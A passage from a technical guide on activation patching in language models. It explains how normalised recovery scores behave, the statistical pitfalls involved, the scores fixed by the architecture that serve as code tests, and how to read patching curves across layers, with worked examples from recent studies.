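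A model's logits don't vary randomly from run to run in this way, but they do vary with irrelevant details of wording, and rounding adds more error. Researchers often run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. In the TransformerLens demo, the logit for "Mary" is about 18. At that size, the 0.2 gap in the example above is less than two rounding steps, so that pair might have no real gap.

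A minimum gap therefore has to be larger than irrelevant changes to the margin. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which applies the formula to models that read values from bar charts, checked that no sample had a gap below 0.000001. That rules out division by zero, but a gap of 0.01 would pass the check, and a meaningless change of 0.05 would then score 5. To set a more useful threshold, researchers can reword prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the choice and measure how far the margin moves.

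Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, which studies TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. Their score has the same form, with a predicted number in place of the margin. They gave the model 50 features and asked it to predict the square of the features' sum. When they replaced 25 of the features with random values, some predictions rose and others fell, leaving an average gap of about −0.05. Adding 3 to each of ten features instead gave a gap of −1.81. With the first corruption and 512 samples, some percentages looked large, but the peaks changed with the random seed. They treated those results as uninformative and reported the results from the second corruption.

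The ratio of means protects against individual small gaps, but it fails when large gaps of opposite sign cancel, as this case also shows. Researchers can prevent this in preference experiments by defining the margin so that the clean answer always comes first and checking that every gap is positive.

In a simpler task, where the target was a · b + c, the result depended on how many samples the model evaluated at once. With one evaluation sample, patching the position of the test label recovered 100% of the prediction, and patching any other position recovered almost nothing. With 64 samples, the gap was too small to give a valid recovery score at any layer. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the computation can't be localised to one position when the output is averaged over many samples. That may be right, since one position can hardly control 64 predictions, but the missing scores are not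 evidence for it, because an undefined ratio doesn't mean that the patch restored nothing. The small absolute changes are also hard to interpret, because a small gap leaves little to restore.

When a gap is small by design, raw logit differences are a better choice than percentages. As a control, Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the Latin phrase that triggers the switch to French. The scrambled and corrupted prompts gave almost identical logit differences, so the team plotted the raw values. Patching left the curve flat at every layer, a clear null result that percentages would have turned into large swings.

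### Filtering pairs, and what the filter selects

Researchers usually deal with small gaps by discarding the pairs that have them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built 200 pairs of goals for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to classify as short-term or long-term, and kept the 160 that passed an accuracy filter. The average gap in those pairs was about 22 to 28 logits, depending on the type of goal, so dividing by it caused no trouble. In a separate gradient-based analysis, they dropped the roughly 2% of cases in which the two runs had nearly equal scores. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) attempted 100 pairs of mathematics questions with and without typing errors, and kept the 84 whose clean version the model answered correctly.

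The results then describe only the pairs that pass the filter, as with the exam questions that Poonia and Jain filtered. If the model computes easy and hard cases differently, the results will not show how it computes the hard ones.

The filter also affects the two averages differently. Dropping the pair with a gap of 0.2 from the example raises the mean of ratios from −0.625 to 0.75, but raises the ratio of means only from 0.62 to 0.75. A mean of ratios can therefore depend more on the threshold than on the model. Reporting the score at two or three thresholds shows how much it depends on the threshold.

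Any threshold should use only the clean and corrupted margins, and the researcher should set it before looking at any patched run. Discarding pairs because their scores look extreme selects on the result and would remove the cases where the patch moved the model the wrong way.

### Uncertainty

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval with few assumptions. From N pairs, the researcher draws N at random with replacement, computes the score for this sample, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Each pair's three margins stay together when it is drawn, since prompts with a high clean margin may also have a high patched margin. If the score is a ratio of means, both the numerator and the denominator are recomputed for each sample, because reusing the original average gap as the denominator would ignore the uncertainty in that gap.

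The example shows that two pairs can establish little. A quarter of the draws contain the first pair twice and score 0.75, half contain both pairs and score 0.62, and a quarter contain the second pair twice and score −2.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues resampled their 160 pairs 10,000 times and called an effect significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. They didn't correct for testing 36 layers. If a patch had no effect at any layer, and the intervals were accurate, about 1.8 of the 36 intervals would still exclude zero on average. They say that most of their main effects are large enough to survive a correction and advise caution about the smaller ones.

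Pairs are often related, which makes confidence intervals that treat them as independent too narrow. The eight pairs in the TransformerLens demo come from four sentences, so it makes sense to resample sentences rather than pairs. A comparison of two patches should score both on the same resampled prompts. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It patches each recipient prompt once from the corresponding donor and once from a mismatched one, then resamples the recipients 2,000 times to get an interval for the difference.

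The bootstrap becomes unreliable when the average gap is close to zero. Franz recommends a check based on Fieller's method, an older way of computing intervals for ratios. Under this method, a 95% interval is finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. Suppose the average gap is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3. Zero is then a plausible value for the gap, so arbitrarily large scores are plausible too. An ordinary bootstrap still returns a finite interval, but its true coverage can be far below 95%. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) finds similar problems in simulations with a few thousand observations.

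Franz also warns that if researchers publish a ratio only when its interval is finite, the published intervals can contain the true value much less often than 95% of the time. Someone who tries several prompt designs and reports results only for those with a clear gap should therefore mention the others.

### Scores below 0 and above 1

The formula gives the corrupted run a score of 0 and the clean run a score of 1, but a patched run can score outside that range. With a clean margin of +3 and a corrupted margin of −1, a patched margin of −2 scores −0.25 and one of +4 scores 1.25. Zhang and Nanda write only that the score "typically" lies between 0 and 1.

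A patched run combines one clean vector with an otherwise corrupted context, a combination that occurs in neither original run. If the copied vector contains something like "choose the first option listed", and the corrupted prompt lists the options in the other order, the patch would push the model away from the clean answer. The score can exceed 1 if information at earlier positions partly opposed the answer in the clean run. The corrupted prompt may lack that information, leaving the copied vector's effect unopposed.

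Gupta and colleagues observed both kinds. Replacing one attention head's output with its clean version moved TabPFN's prediction the wrong way by 25.5% of the gap. They attribute this to the two runs having diverged by that depth. On the simpler task, restoring the corrupted feature recovered more than 100% in the early layers. Values far outside the range can also mean that a run is broken. Kulumba and colleagues found suppression above 100% when they corrupted prompts with noise, and attributed it to degenerate activations.

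Clipping scores to the range from 0 to 1 hides these cases and biases the average. In the two-pair example, clipping turns −2 into 0 and raises the mean of ratios from −0.625 to 0.375. The clipped scores no longer show that the patch shifted the model away from the clean answer in one pair. Clipping also makes noise look like an effect. If a useless patch scores +0.1 on half the pairs and −0.1 on the other half, the average is 0 before clipping and 0.05 after. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* leaves its scores unclipped. If a few extreme values make a plot hard to read, the researcher can limit the axis and leave the scores unchanged.

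### When 1 means something else

Papers use the words "recovery" and "normalised" for several different quantities, so a score of 1 can't be interpreted without the formula.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a recurrent language model rather than a transformer, and divided by the absolute value of the gap. This makes a difference when the model gets a pair wrong. Suppose the margin is −1 in the clean run and +1 in the corrupted run. A patch that restores the clean run exactly brings the margin to −1. The ordinary score is then −2 / −2 = 1, but dividing by the absolute value gives −2 / 2 = −1. To score 1 with the absolute value, the patch would have to raise the margin to +3.

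They made the change because maximising the ordinary score on such a pair would make the model more wrong. The change is sensible when searching for the parts of a model that perform a task correctly, but it gives the wrong sign when testing whether a vector carries the clean run's preference, because that preference is the target even if it is a mistake. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also replace a gap of zero with 1, so a raw change of 0.8 logits counts as 80% recovery in the average. Some of their plots show 1 minus the score, so 0 means the uncorrupted behaviour and 1 means the corrupted behaviour.

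Rios-Sialer and colleagues supplement the logit difference with two scores based on log-probabilities. One tracks the clean answer and reaches +1 at full recovery. The other tracks the corrupted answer and reaches −1 at full recovery, because that answer has to become less likely, so −1 does not indicate a harmful patch. Together, the scores show whether a patch works by promoting the clean answer or suppressing the corrupted one, which the logit difference can't show.

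A reward model gives each response a number, which developers use to train language models. In reward-lens, a score of 1 means that a patch "fully kills the preference", in Nadaf's words. By default, he copies activations from the response with the lower reward into the run on the preferred one, then divides the fall in reward by the original difference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the corresponding quantity disruption. These scores can also exceed 1. On one pair, patching the first feed-forward layer changed the reward by 30.31, while the average difference between responses of that kind was 6.4. If the pair's original difference were equal to that average, the score would be about 4.7.

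Other measures count answers. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares texts by the same author with texts by different authors. Its main measure, chosen to avoid tiny denominators, is the share of cases ranked correctly by the clean model in which the patched model still ranks the same-author text higher. Chance is 0.5, so a patch that restores nothing can score well above 0. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* reports the percentage of valid answers alongside the rate for mismatched donors, because some patches produce a valid answer without carrying the relevant information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) puts the share of changed first tokens into the recovery formula. These counts are robust to small gaps, but they count an answer that barely flips as a full recovery.

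*Refit the Probe* (2026) normalises the logit of the clean answer alone. It reports 97.5% recovery on one task and 98.4% on another, with one block still to run after the patch. A single logit can rise along with all the others and leave the preference unchanged, so these figures need the accuracy that the paper gives next to them. Some experiments also divide by the effect of a patch repeated at all later layers, so a score of 1 no longer refers to the clean run.

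The table below gives several of these measures for the runs from the worked example, assuming that "2" and "3" are the only possible answers.

| Quantity | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference margin | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "2" | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.895 |
| Log-probability of "2" | −0.049 | −1.313 | −0.127 | 0.94 |
| Log-probability of "3", score with reversed sign | −3.049 | −0.313 | −2.127 | −0.66 |
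| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.075 | 0.031 | 0.97 |
| Whether "2" is the top answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

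## Scores fixed by the architecture, and the code checks they provide

Some scores in a sweep over layers are the same for every transformer, whatever it has learned. They are not evidence about a particular model, but they are useful for testing the code before an experiment, because code that gets them wrong has a bug.

### Deriving the fixed scores

At the last position, n, the output of block ℓ+1 depends only on the block's input there and on what attention reads from the earlier positions:

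x(ℓ+1, n) = B[x(ℓ, n); keys and values of positions 1 to n−1]

where B stands for everything that block ℓ+1 does. The keys and values come from the earlier positions' vectors at layer ℓ. After the last block, the model computes the logits from x(L, n) alone. The weights are the same in every run, so if a step receives the same inputs in two runs, it produces the same output.

Patching the final token after the last block gives a score of 1. No later block can add information from the corrupted prompt, so the logits depend only on the copied vector and equal the clean logits. The patched margin therefore equals the clean margin, which makes the score's numerator and denominator the same. The score is also 1 if it uses probabilities or KL divergence, or if the model is Mamba-130M, which is recurrent and has no attention. *Refit the Probe* reports a recovery of 1.000 for this patch in Mamba-130M,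 with no variation across four fine-tuned copies, but calls the result trivial and uses it only as a sanity check.

At the other end of the network, the embedding depends on the token and, in GPT-2, on its position number. If both match, the patch replaces a vector with an identical one, so the score is exactly 0. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which leaves the embedding unchanged and rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. In those models, the embedding patch scores 0 whenever the prompts end in the same token, even if their lengths differ. Patching any position before the first difference between the two prompts also changes nothing, because later tokens can't affect earlier positions and the vectors there are identical in both runs at every layer.

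The third fixed score comes from patching every position at one layer, with prompts of equal length. Block ℓ+1 then receives the same input as in the clean run, so it and every later block produce their clean outputs at every position, and the score is 1 whichever layer is patched.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, call this the residual Markov property, meaning that the vectors at one layer determine the output regardless of how the model computed them. They tested it by running SmolLM2-135M on "What is the capital of Australia?" and copying its whole residual stream into a run on "What language is spoken in France?". Whichever of the 30 layers they patched, the model answered "Canberra" and the KL divergence from the donor run's output was exactly zero. They got the same result at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The divergence has to be measured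 from the donor run, because a patch that did nothing would give zero divergence from the recipient run.

Qasim and colleagues replaced the vectors at all positions, including the one for "Australia", so their result doesn't imply that the final token's vector holds the answer at every layer. Final-token patching leaves the earlier vectors corrupted. Patching a layer's entire output also replaces every position, so it gives perfect recovery at every layer. The *Activation Patching Guide* for mlxterp, a library for studying models on Apple hardware, lists it as a common mistake for this reason. Such a patch can't show which layers are important, but it is ideal for testing code.

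The architecture therefore guarantees a score of 1 after the last block, and only scores between the two ends are informative about the model. This is easy to miss when a paper reports raw changes. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes uses a word it has been told to avoid, such as "Paris" in answer to a question about the capital of France. Rana copied the final token's vector from a run without the ban into a run with it. In cases where the model had obeyed, the probability of the forbidden word rose by 0.24 when Rana patched after the second-to-last block and by 0.38 after the last one. The 0.38 is the average difference between the two unpatched runs. Patching after the last block reproduces that difference in any model, whatever its size, so only the 0.24 is informative about Qwen, though Rana presents both as evidence that the late layers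 carry the instruction's effect.

### Why the curve need not rise steadily

The curve starts at 0 and ends at 1, but it can fall between layers. A patch at layer ℓ gives block ℓ+1 the clean final-token vector, but the block still reads the corrupted earlier positions. A patch at layer ℓ+1 inserts the vector that the same block computed while reading the clean earlier positions. The two runs are otherwise the same, so the difference between their scores is the effect of what block ℓ+1 reads from the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. The score falls when that information opposes the clean answer.

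Models contain components that work this way, such as the head in GPT-2 small that lowers the preference for the correct name. In the following invented example, each of a model's four blocks adds to the margin an amount that depends only on which prompt it reads.

| Block | Added in the clean run | Added in the corrupted run | Difference | Score when patching after this block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
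| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +5 | 0 | +5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Total | +3 | −1 | +4 | |

With the patch after block 2, the margin includes the +5 from the clean run but not the −2 that followed it, so it reaches 4 and the score exceeds 1. In this simple model, each score is the sum of the differences so far, divided by the gap. In a real model, each block's contribution also depends on the outputs of earlier blocks, so the scores aren't simple sums, but the comparison between neighbouring layers still holds exactly.

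In Rana's data, the score rises above 1 before the last block. On the 125 patched prompts where the model used the forbidden word anyway, the ban had on average made the word more likely, so restoring the vector from the run without the ban lowered its probability. The drop was largest, at 0.15, three blocks before the end, and was between 0.11 and 0.14 at the last two layers. The patch after the last block has to reproduce the full gap between the two runs, which gives a score of 1, so the larger drop three blocks before the end corresponds to a score of roughly 1.1 to 1.4.

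### Tests to run first

We can use the fixed scores directly as tests. We can also test the self-patch, where saving a vector from the corrupted run and writing it back into the same place in the same run should change nothing.

| Test | Required result | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch at each layer | same logits as in the unpatched run | saving in one place and writing in another; leftover hooks; a modified cache |
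| Clean final-token vector after the last block | score of 1 | a hook that never runs; the wrong position; a vector that the model has already normalised |
| Clean embedding of a matching final token | score of 0 | a vector from the wrong layer |
| All positions at each layer, prompts of equal length | score of 1 | a hook that fails at some layers; a patch that covers only part of the stream |
| Logits at earlier positions during any final-token patch | same as in the corrupted run | a patch that spreads to other positions |

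No single test is enough. A hook that never runs passes the self-patch test because it changes nothing. Code that always writes the last layer's vector passes the test after the last block because that is the right vector there. If the code saves and writes at the second-to-last token by mistake, it passes the self-patch test, but the patch after the last block scores 0 instead of 1. The tests need only one or two prompt pairs, with a gap large enough for a meaningful score. A sweep over the inputs to each block doesn't include the patch after the last block, so the researcher has to add it separately.

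Checks that require an exact match should produce one, as long as the runs being compared use the same precision, batch size and software settings. Rana checks that patching nothing reproduces the original probability exactly, and runs the checks in 32-bit precision although the experiments use bfloat16. This is sensible because rounding errors can be large. In bfloat16, placing the same prompt in different batches changed the next-token probability by a median of 0.003, but by more than 0.04 for a tenth of the 250 prompts and by 0.18 in the worst case. A self-patch can therefore fail simply because the patched runs are batched and the unpatched ones aren't. Matching the two setups is better than widening the tolerance until the test passes, because a tolerance of 0.18 would hide most real faults.

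### The flat curve in StableLM-2

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) ran models on questions followed by a correct or an incorrect answer, then copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time. The score was the normalised recovery of the correct token's logit. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it averaged 1.13 in the middle layers and 1.01 in the late layers, and was about as high in the earliest layers. On the easier control questions, the average was 1.38.

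Marín traced this to an indexing fault. The code collected the saved states in a list and assumed that entry ℓ was the input to block ℓ. That was true for models that keep their blocks in `model.layers`. StableLM-2's blocks were in `transformer.h`, where the indices didn't match, so the code wrote nearly finished states into every layer. Marín excluded the model from the causal conclusions and released a corrected version of the code that saves and writes through the same hook, which keeps the two aligned in any architecture.

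Normalised recovery can exceed 1 without any fault, and in the four-block example above it reaches 1.25. Marín distrusts the result partly because normalised recovery "cannot legitimately exceed 1", which is too strong. A rule that rejects scores above 1 would discard cases like the four-block example, and it would have missed the same indexing fault if the curve had been flat at 0.95.

Marín's other, better reason is that a patch at the first layer can't supply the computation that later layers have yet to do. If the two prompts end in the same token, the curve has to start at 0. A curve that is near 1 at the first layer and stays there shows that the copied vector already contains the results of later processing. A single run of the embedding test would have revealed this error.

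A flat curve is correct in one design, where the prompts differ only in their last token. All earlier positions then hold identical vectors, so copying the final token's vector at any layer turns the rest of the run into the clean run, and every prompt scores exactly 1. Marín's description of the method fits this design, since it appends a single correct or incorrect token to the same question. StableLM-2's scores would still be wrong, because their standard deviation across questions was about 0.8 when it should have been 0. The scores of the two models Marín kept would also be wrong, because recovery in the late layers averaged −0.05 in LLaMA-2 13B and 0.16 in Mistral 7B instead of 1. Marín concluded from these averages that no single layer restores the correct answer.

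However, the example answers in Marín's appendix are whole sentences, such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." If the patched runs contained these, the prompts differed at many positions and the score isn't fixed. The near-zero scores could therefore be a finding or a second fault, depending on which version the experiment used. Patching all positions, on a pair of prompts of equal length, would show whether the code works on these two models.

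### Faults in saving, looping and caching

Many faults come from saving one quantity and overwriting another. *Refit the Probe* points out that when Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a list of hidden states for the Pythia models, the last entry has already gone through the final normalisation, so it is not the residual stream after the last block. If the code writes it back as that block's output, the model normalises it a second time, and the score is generally not 1. Mamba blocks return two tensors, the block's own update and the stream before that update, and the stream after the block is their sum. Saving only the second tensor gives a vector from one block earlier. Its relative difference from the correct vector was 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end.

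Requesting that list of hidden states while patching can itself cause errors. From version 4.40 of the library, the request installs hooks on every layer, and Marín found that these hooks and the patching hooks can call each other endlessly. Sometimes the program crashed, and sometimes it returned "not a number" for the logits without warning. Averaging functions that skip missing values would then compute a score from only the remaining prompts, so the code should count invalid values before it averages. Marín no longer requests the hidden states during patched runs, installs one hook at a time, and removes it even if the run crashes.

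Another fault comes from how Python handles functions created in a loop. Suppose the code loops over the layers, stores each clean vector in `clean_act`, and creates a hook that returns `clean_act`. The hook looks up the variable when it runs, not when it is created. If all the hooks run after the loop has finished, each one writes the last layer's vector, as mlxterp warns. The resulting curve can be high and flat, much like StableLM-2's. Passing the vector to the hook as a fixed argument, as mlxterp's `replace_with` function does, prevents this.

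Attention caches, which store the keys and values of processed tokens to avoid recomputing them, cause subtler errors. In the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified, so those patches could affect later runs. The corrected version runs the whole prompt without a cache for every patch. A self-patch would reveal this fault if made after several real patches, but not if made at the start.

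A final-token patch never changes the earlier positions' keys and values, so in principle a researcher can cache them once for the corrupted prompt and then process only the last token for each layer. This saves a lot of computation on long prompts. Each run needs its own copy of the cache, because the software adds the last token's keys and values to it. The result also needs checking against a full run. Qasim and colleagues found that six models generated identical 30-token texts with and without a cache. But when they recomputed keys and values from the residual stream in Gemma 3-4B, accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance. Most of that model's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the recomputation bypassed the position handling and masking that such layers need.

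If the model writes a longer answer after the patch, the hook runs again for every new token and, without a safeguard, writes the saved prompt vector onto each one. The code for *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) prevents this by patching only when the model processes more than one token at once, which happens during the prompt but not during generation. With the caching shortcut above, this safeguard would disable the patch entirely, because the model would process the last prompt token by itself.

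That study also shows what a self-patch can reveal about an experiment's design. It compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, on instructions such as writing without commas. For 215 instructions that the model followed in one mode but not the other, the researchers copied activations from the successful prompt into the failed one, at every position the prompts shared, and let the model answer again. This turned between 14% and 59% of the failures into successes, depending on the model and the type of instruction. The rate was nearly the same whether they patched attention outputs, feed-forward outputs or the residual stream. It was higher for instructions about exact form than for those that require planning. The researchers took this as a sign that the prompt's activations more often hold what the model needs to follow instructions about form.

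The two prompts differ only at the end, where switching reasoning off adds an empty reasoning block. All the shared positions therefore hold the same vectors in both, apart from rounding. The patches replaced these vectors with copies of themselves and should have restored nothing, so the successes must have another source. Rounding could be the cause, since a single changed token can alter the rest of a long answer, and so could a difference between the original runs and the patched ones. Regenerating the failed answers with a self-patch would measure how many succeed without any information from the other prompt.

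## Reading the curve over layers

Between its fixed endpoints, the curve depends on what the model has learned. Suppose patching the final token scores 0.1 after block 14 and 0.9 after block 15. Neighbouring scores differ only because of what attention in the block between them takes from earlier positions, so the rise comes from information that block 15 moved to the final position. From that layer on, the copied vector alone restores most of the preference, even though every later block still attends to the corrupted prompt.

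A vector can restore the preference without containing the answer, because it may hold an instruction or an intermediate result that the remaining blocks turn into the answer. The curve also shows when information arrives, which may be earlier than when the model processes it. Suppose attention brings two numbers to the final position in block 15, and the feed-forward network in block 18 adds them. A patch after block 15 copies both numbers, and the patched run then adds them in block 18, as the clean run did. The score is already 1 at layer 15, so the curve doesn't show that the addition happens in block 18.

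### The handover between positions

The final position gets its information from earlier ones, so the curve for patches at the earlier position usually falls at about the depth where the curve for the final position rises. In Nanda's experiment on GPT-2 small, this happened around the eighth and ninth blocks. The earlier position still holds the information after that, but patching it comes too late because attention has already copied the corrupted version to the final token.

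In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) measured both curves for Llama-3-8B on three-digit addition problems whose sums the model can give as a single token. The prompts in each pair had different sums, and the model answered both correctly. One patch copied only the final token's vector, and the other copied the vectors at every position but the last. The table shows how often the model then gave exactly the donor's sum.

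| Layer patched | Patch at the final token | Patch at all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17 to 32 | 100% | about 0% |

The transfer takes a single block, and a second experiment supports this. When Yan set the attention output to zero in every block from 17 onwards, accuracy fell from 100% to about 0%, but when Yan started at block 18 instead, it stayed at 99.9% or higher. Yan places the boundary at layer 16 in some passages and at layer 17 in others, but the two experiments together suggest that attention in block 17 completes the transfer.

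The two curves are rarely such neat mirror images, especially when the second patch covers only one earlier token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. One prompt asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and its counterpart asked the same about a hexagon. Both prompts included the model's own reasoning, with a sentence stating the answer at the same position. Patching the answer token in that sentence moved the normalised logit difference by up to about 0.5. This effect faded in the middle layers, at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the patch, so the 0.5 could be a restored preference or a disrupted one.

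The patch produced only half of the full effect because it did not change the question or the rest of the reasoning, which also differed between the prompts, so the final token could still get the other answer from them. The effect was stronger when the patched sentence contained the same formatting tag as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this repetition activates induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. A low curve at one earlier token can therefore mean that the information is spread over several tokens.

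The earlier position also holds the token itself, along with anything the model has computed there. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which splits numbers into single digits, for the larger of two numbers. In one case, the clean prompt contained 55 and 70, and the corrupted prompt contained 55 and 33. After a patch at the last digit of the second number, the model answered "30". It had switched to the second number, but combined the unpatched tens digit of 33 with the units digit of 70. At layer 13, such patches produced the expected first digit in 98% of cases but the expected whole number in only 11.5%, so a score based on the first digit would have shown an almost perfect transfer.

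### A patch that transfers the question

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) designed prompts that show which kind of information a patch transfers. They built 15 datasets in six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern repetition, and type hints in code. Each prompt combines a context with a request, and within a dataset every request makes sense for every context. For example, the donor prompt tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, while the recipient prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character. After a patch, the model could give the recipient's own answer, "Bob", or the donor's answer, "London". It could also answer the donor's question about the recipient's story, giving "Paris".

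The researchers tested 18 open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70b, and studied the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model's accuracy exceeded 70%. For every layer, they averaged the results of 100 patches of the final token between randomly chosen prompts. They tracked the probability of each of the three possible answers rather than a preference margin, and expressed it relative to the probability the model normally gives the correct answer. They also measured accuracy on a scale where 0 is the accuracy from answering a random request about the context and 1 is the model's usual accuracy.

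In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 blocks, patches before layer 13 left the recipient's answer unchanged. With patches around layers 15 and 16, the model applied the donor's question to the recipient's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. The accuracy of these combined answers jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. With patches after layer 27, the model gave the donor's answer with more than 80% of its usual probability.

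Most patching experiments can't distinguish the last two outcomes, because their prompts share a context. If both prompts contain the same story about Bob in Paris and only the question differs, applying the donor's question to the recipient's story gives the donor's answer. The score is then 1 whether the vector holds the question or the answer. If only the story differs, a vector that holds just the question doesn't change the recipient's answer, so the score is 0. The last two columns of the table show the scores implied by the Pythia-2.8b results if each outcome is complete.

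| Layer patched | Answer with different questions and stories | Score if only the question differs | Score if only the story differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 13 | "Bob" | 0 | 0 |
| 15 to 16 | "Paris" | 1 | 0 |
| after 27 | "London" | 1 | 1 |

The same model doing the same task would therefore produce a curve that rises at layer 15 with one pair of prompts and somewhere between layers 16 and 27 with another. In the "2 or 3" game, the pain and pleasure prompts end in the same instruction and differ in a fact about option 3, so they resemble two stories with one shared question. If models handle the game as they handle these retrieval tasks, the curve should stay flat through the middle layers even though the model uses the clause about pain.

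In 98 of the 106 combinations, the combined answer reached at least 70% of the model's usual probability for a correct answer. The main exception was an abstract pattern-repetition task in large models, which Variengien and Winsor tentatively attribute to the simplicity of the task and the width of the models. The transfer also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. This suggests the vector held the question's meaning, not just features of the prompt's layout. In most models, the best layer for transferring a request was earlier for simple pattern repetition than for other tasks. In Llama 2 70b, it was between layers 39 and 43 for every task.

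A practical test gives further evidence that the middle layers carry a request. The researchers inserted distracting text that led models to name the wrong city, then patched in the final-token vector from a single trusted prompt. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b, and from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410m. The models found the right answers in contexts that the trusted prompt didn't contain, so the vector can't have supplied those answers.

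The model may interpret the question over several blocks at the question's own tokens, then copy the result to the final token, so the jump at layer 15 doesn't mean that block 15 works out what the question asks. In a post about the work, Alexandre Variengien warns against treating the three layers as places where particular computations happen. He describes the middle layer as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer.

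Different mechanisms can also produce the same curve. In Pythia-2.8b, the researchers found individual attention heads that helped retrieve the city only for particular cities, such as Cusco. The clean division into stages appeared at the level of whole layers but not of single components.

### Weekdays, months and the largest number

In arithmetic with days and months, several kinds of information reach the final position one after another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day is two days after Monday, and patched 4,096 prompt pairs. They number blocks from 0, so their layer 18 is the stream after 19 blocks. From about layer 18, copying the final token's vector gave the donor's answer. At layer 15, the same patch transferred only the number of days. For example, patching from "two days after Monday" into "five days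 after Thursday" made the model answer "Saturday", which is two days after Thursday. Patches of this kind worked 81% of the time.

Patching the position of the starting day had no effect after about layer 17, which suggests that attention in block 18 copies the day to the final token. The feed-forward network in the same block then does most of the addition. To separate these steps, Feucht and colleagues trained a method to find small sets of directions in the residual stream, each set controlling one quantity. For the day and month questions, they could change the starting point or the offset separately just before the feed-forward network, with success rates of 93% to 99%. Just after it, control over the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a set of directions for the answer became effective. A curve that samples the stream only between blocks shows the copy and the calculation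 as a single jump.

The vector at layer 18 holds an intermediate result, so recovery there does not show that the answer is already present. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. An ordinary patch between two month questions would score about 1 whether the vector held 14 or February, but patching the relevant directions between different tasks can distinguish the two. Copying them from "6+8=" into a question about months produced "February". Copying them from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the unconverted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and never a month. For month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly even when its final answer was wrong.

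The comparison task shows the same problem with a different kind of intermediate result. When Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three numbers and asked for the largest, the average score for patching the final token jumped from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20. One attention head in that layer attends from the final token to whichever number is largest. The patch transferred the position of the largest number, not its value. Suppose the clean prompt contains 60 and 10, and the corrupted prompt contains 3 and 10. A successful patch makes the model answer "3", because 3 is in the position that 60 held in the clean prompt.

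Hindupur and colleagues therefore score the margin between 3 and 10 with the usual formula. But the clean run answers "60", so its margin between 3 and 10 doesn't come from a model that prefers 3. A patch that makes the model choose 3 outright could score well above 1. Patching after the last block must give a score of exactly 1, even though the model would begin its answer with the 6 of "60". The 0.55 at layer 20 is good evidence of a large effect, but it doesn't mean that the patch restored 55% of a preference.

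### Position before label in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions add another step, because the model has to choose an option and then produce its label. In Olmo 7B Instruct, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the correct answer moved to a different position and the labels stayed A to D, patches changed the answer only from layer 24 on. One attention head was responsible for most of this effect. On harder questions about how a situation continues, layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect.

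When the donor prompt used unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the patch decisively promoted the new label only from layer 29. The change also came at layer 29 when the labels changed from letters to numbers and the correct answer kept its position. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct answer and layer 29 encodes the label at that position. This fits the probing results of Wong and colleagues, who found the favoured content before the letter. If the correct answer's position differs between the two prompts in a pair, a score of 1 at layer 24 may therefore mean "the second option", even though the researcher measured it as a preference for "B".

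Wiegreffe and colleagues also decoded each layer's vector by applying the model's final step for computing logits directly to it. With ordinary labels, the correct label's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, although the patch at layer 24 was already enough to determine the answer. Later blocks could produce the label from the vector at layer 24, but it wasn't yet in a form that the output step could use. With unusual labels, the decoded scores first favoured A, B, C or D, although none of them was in the prompt, and switched to the right label at layer 29.

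### Opposite effects in one dataset

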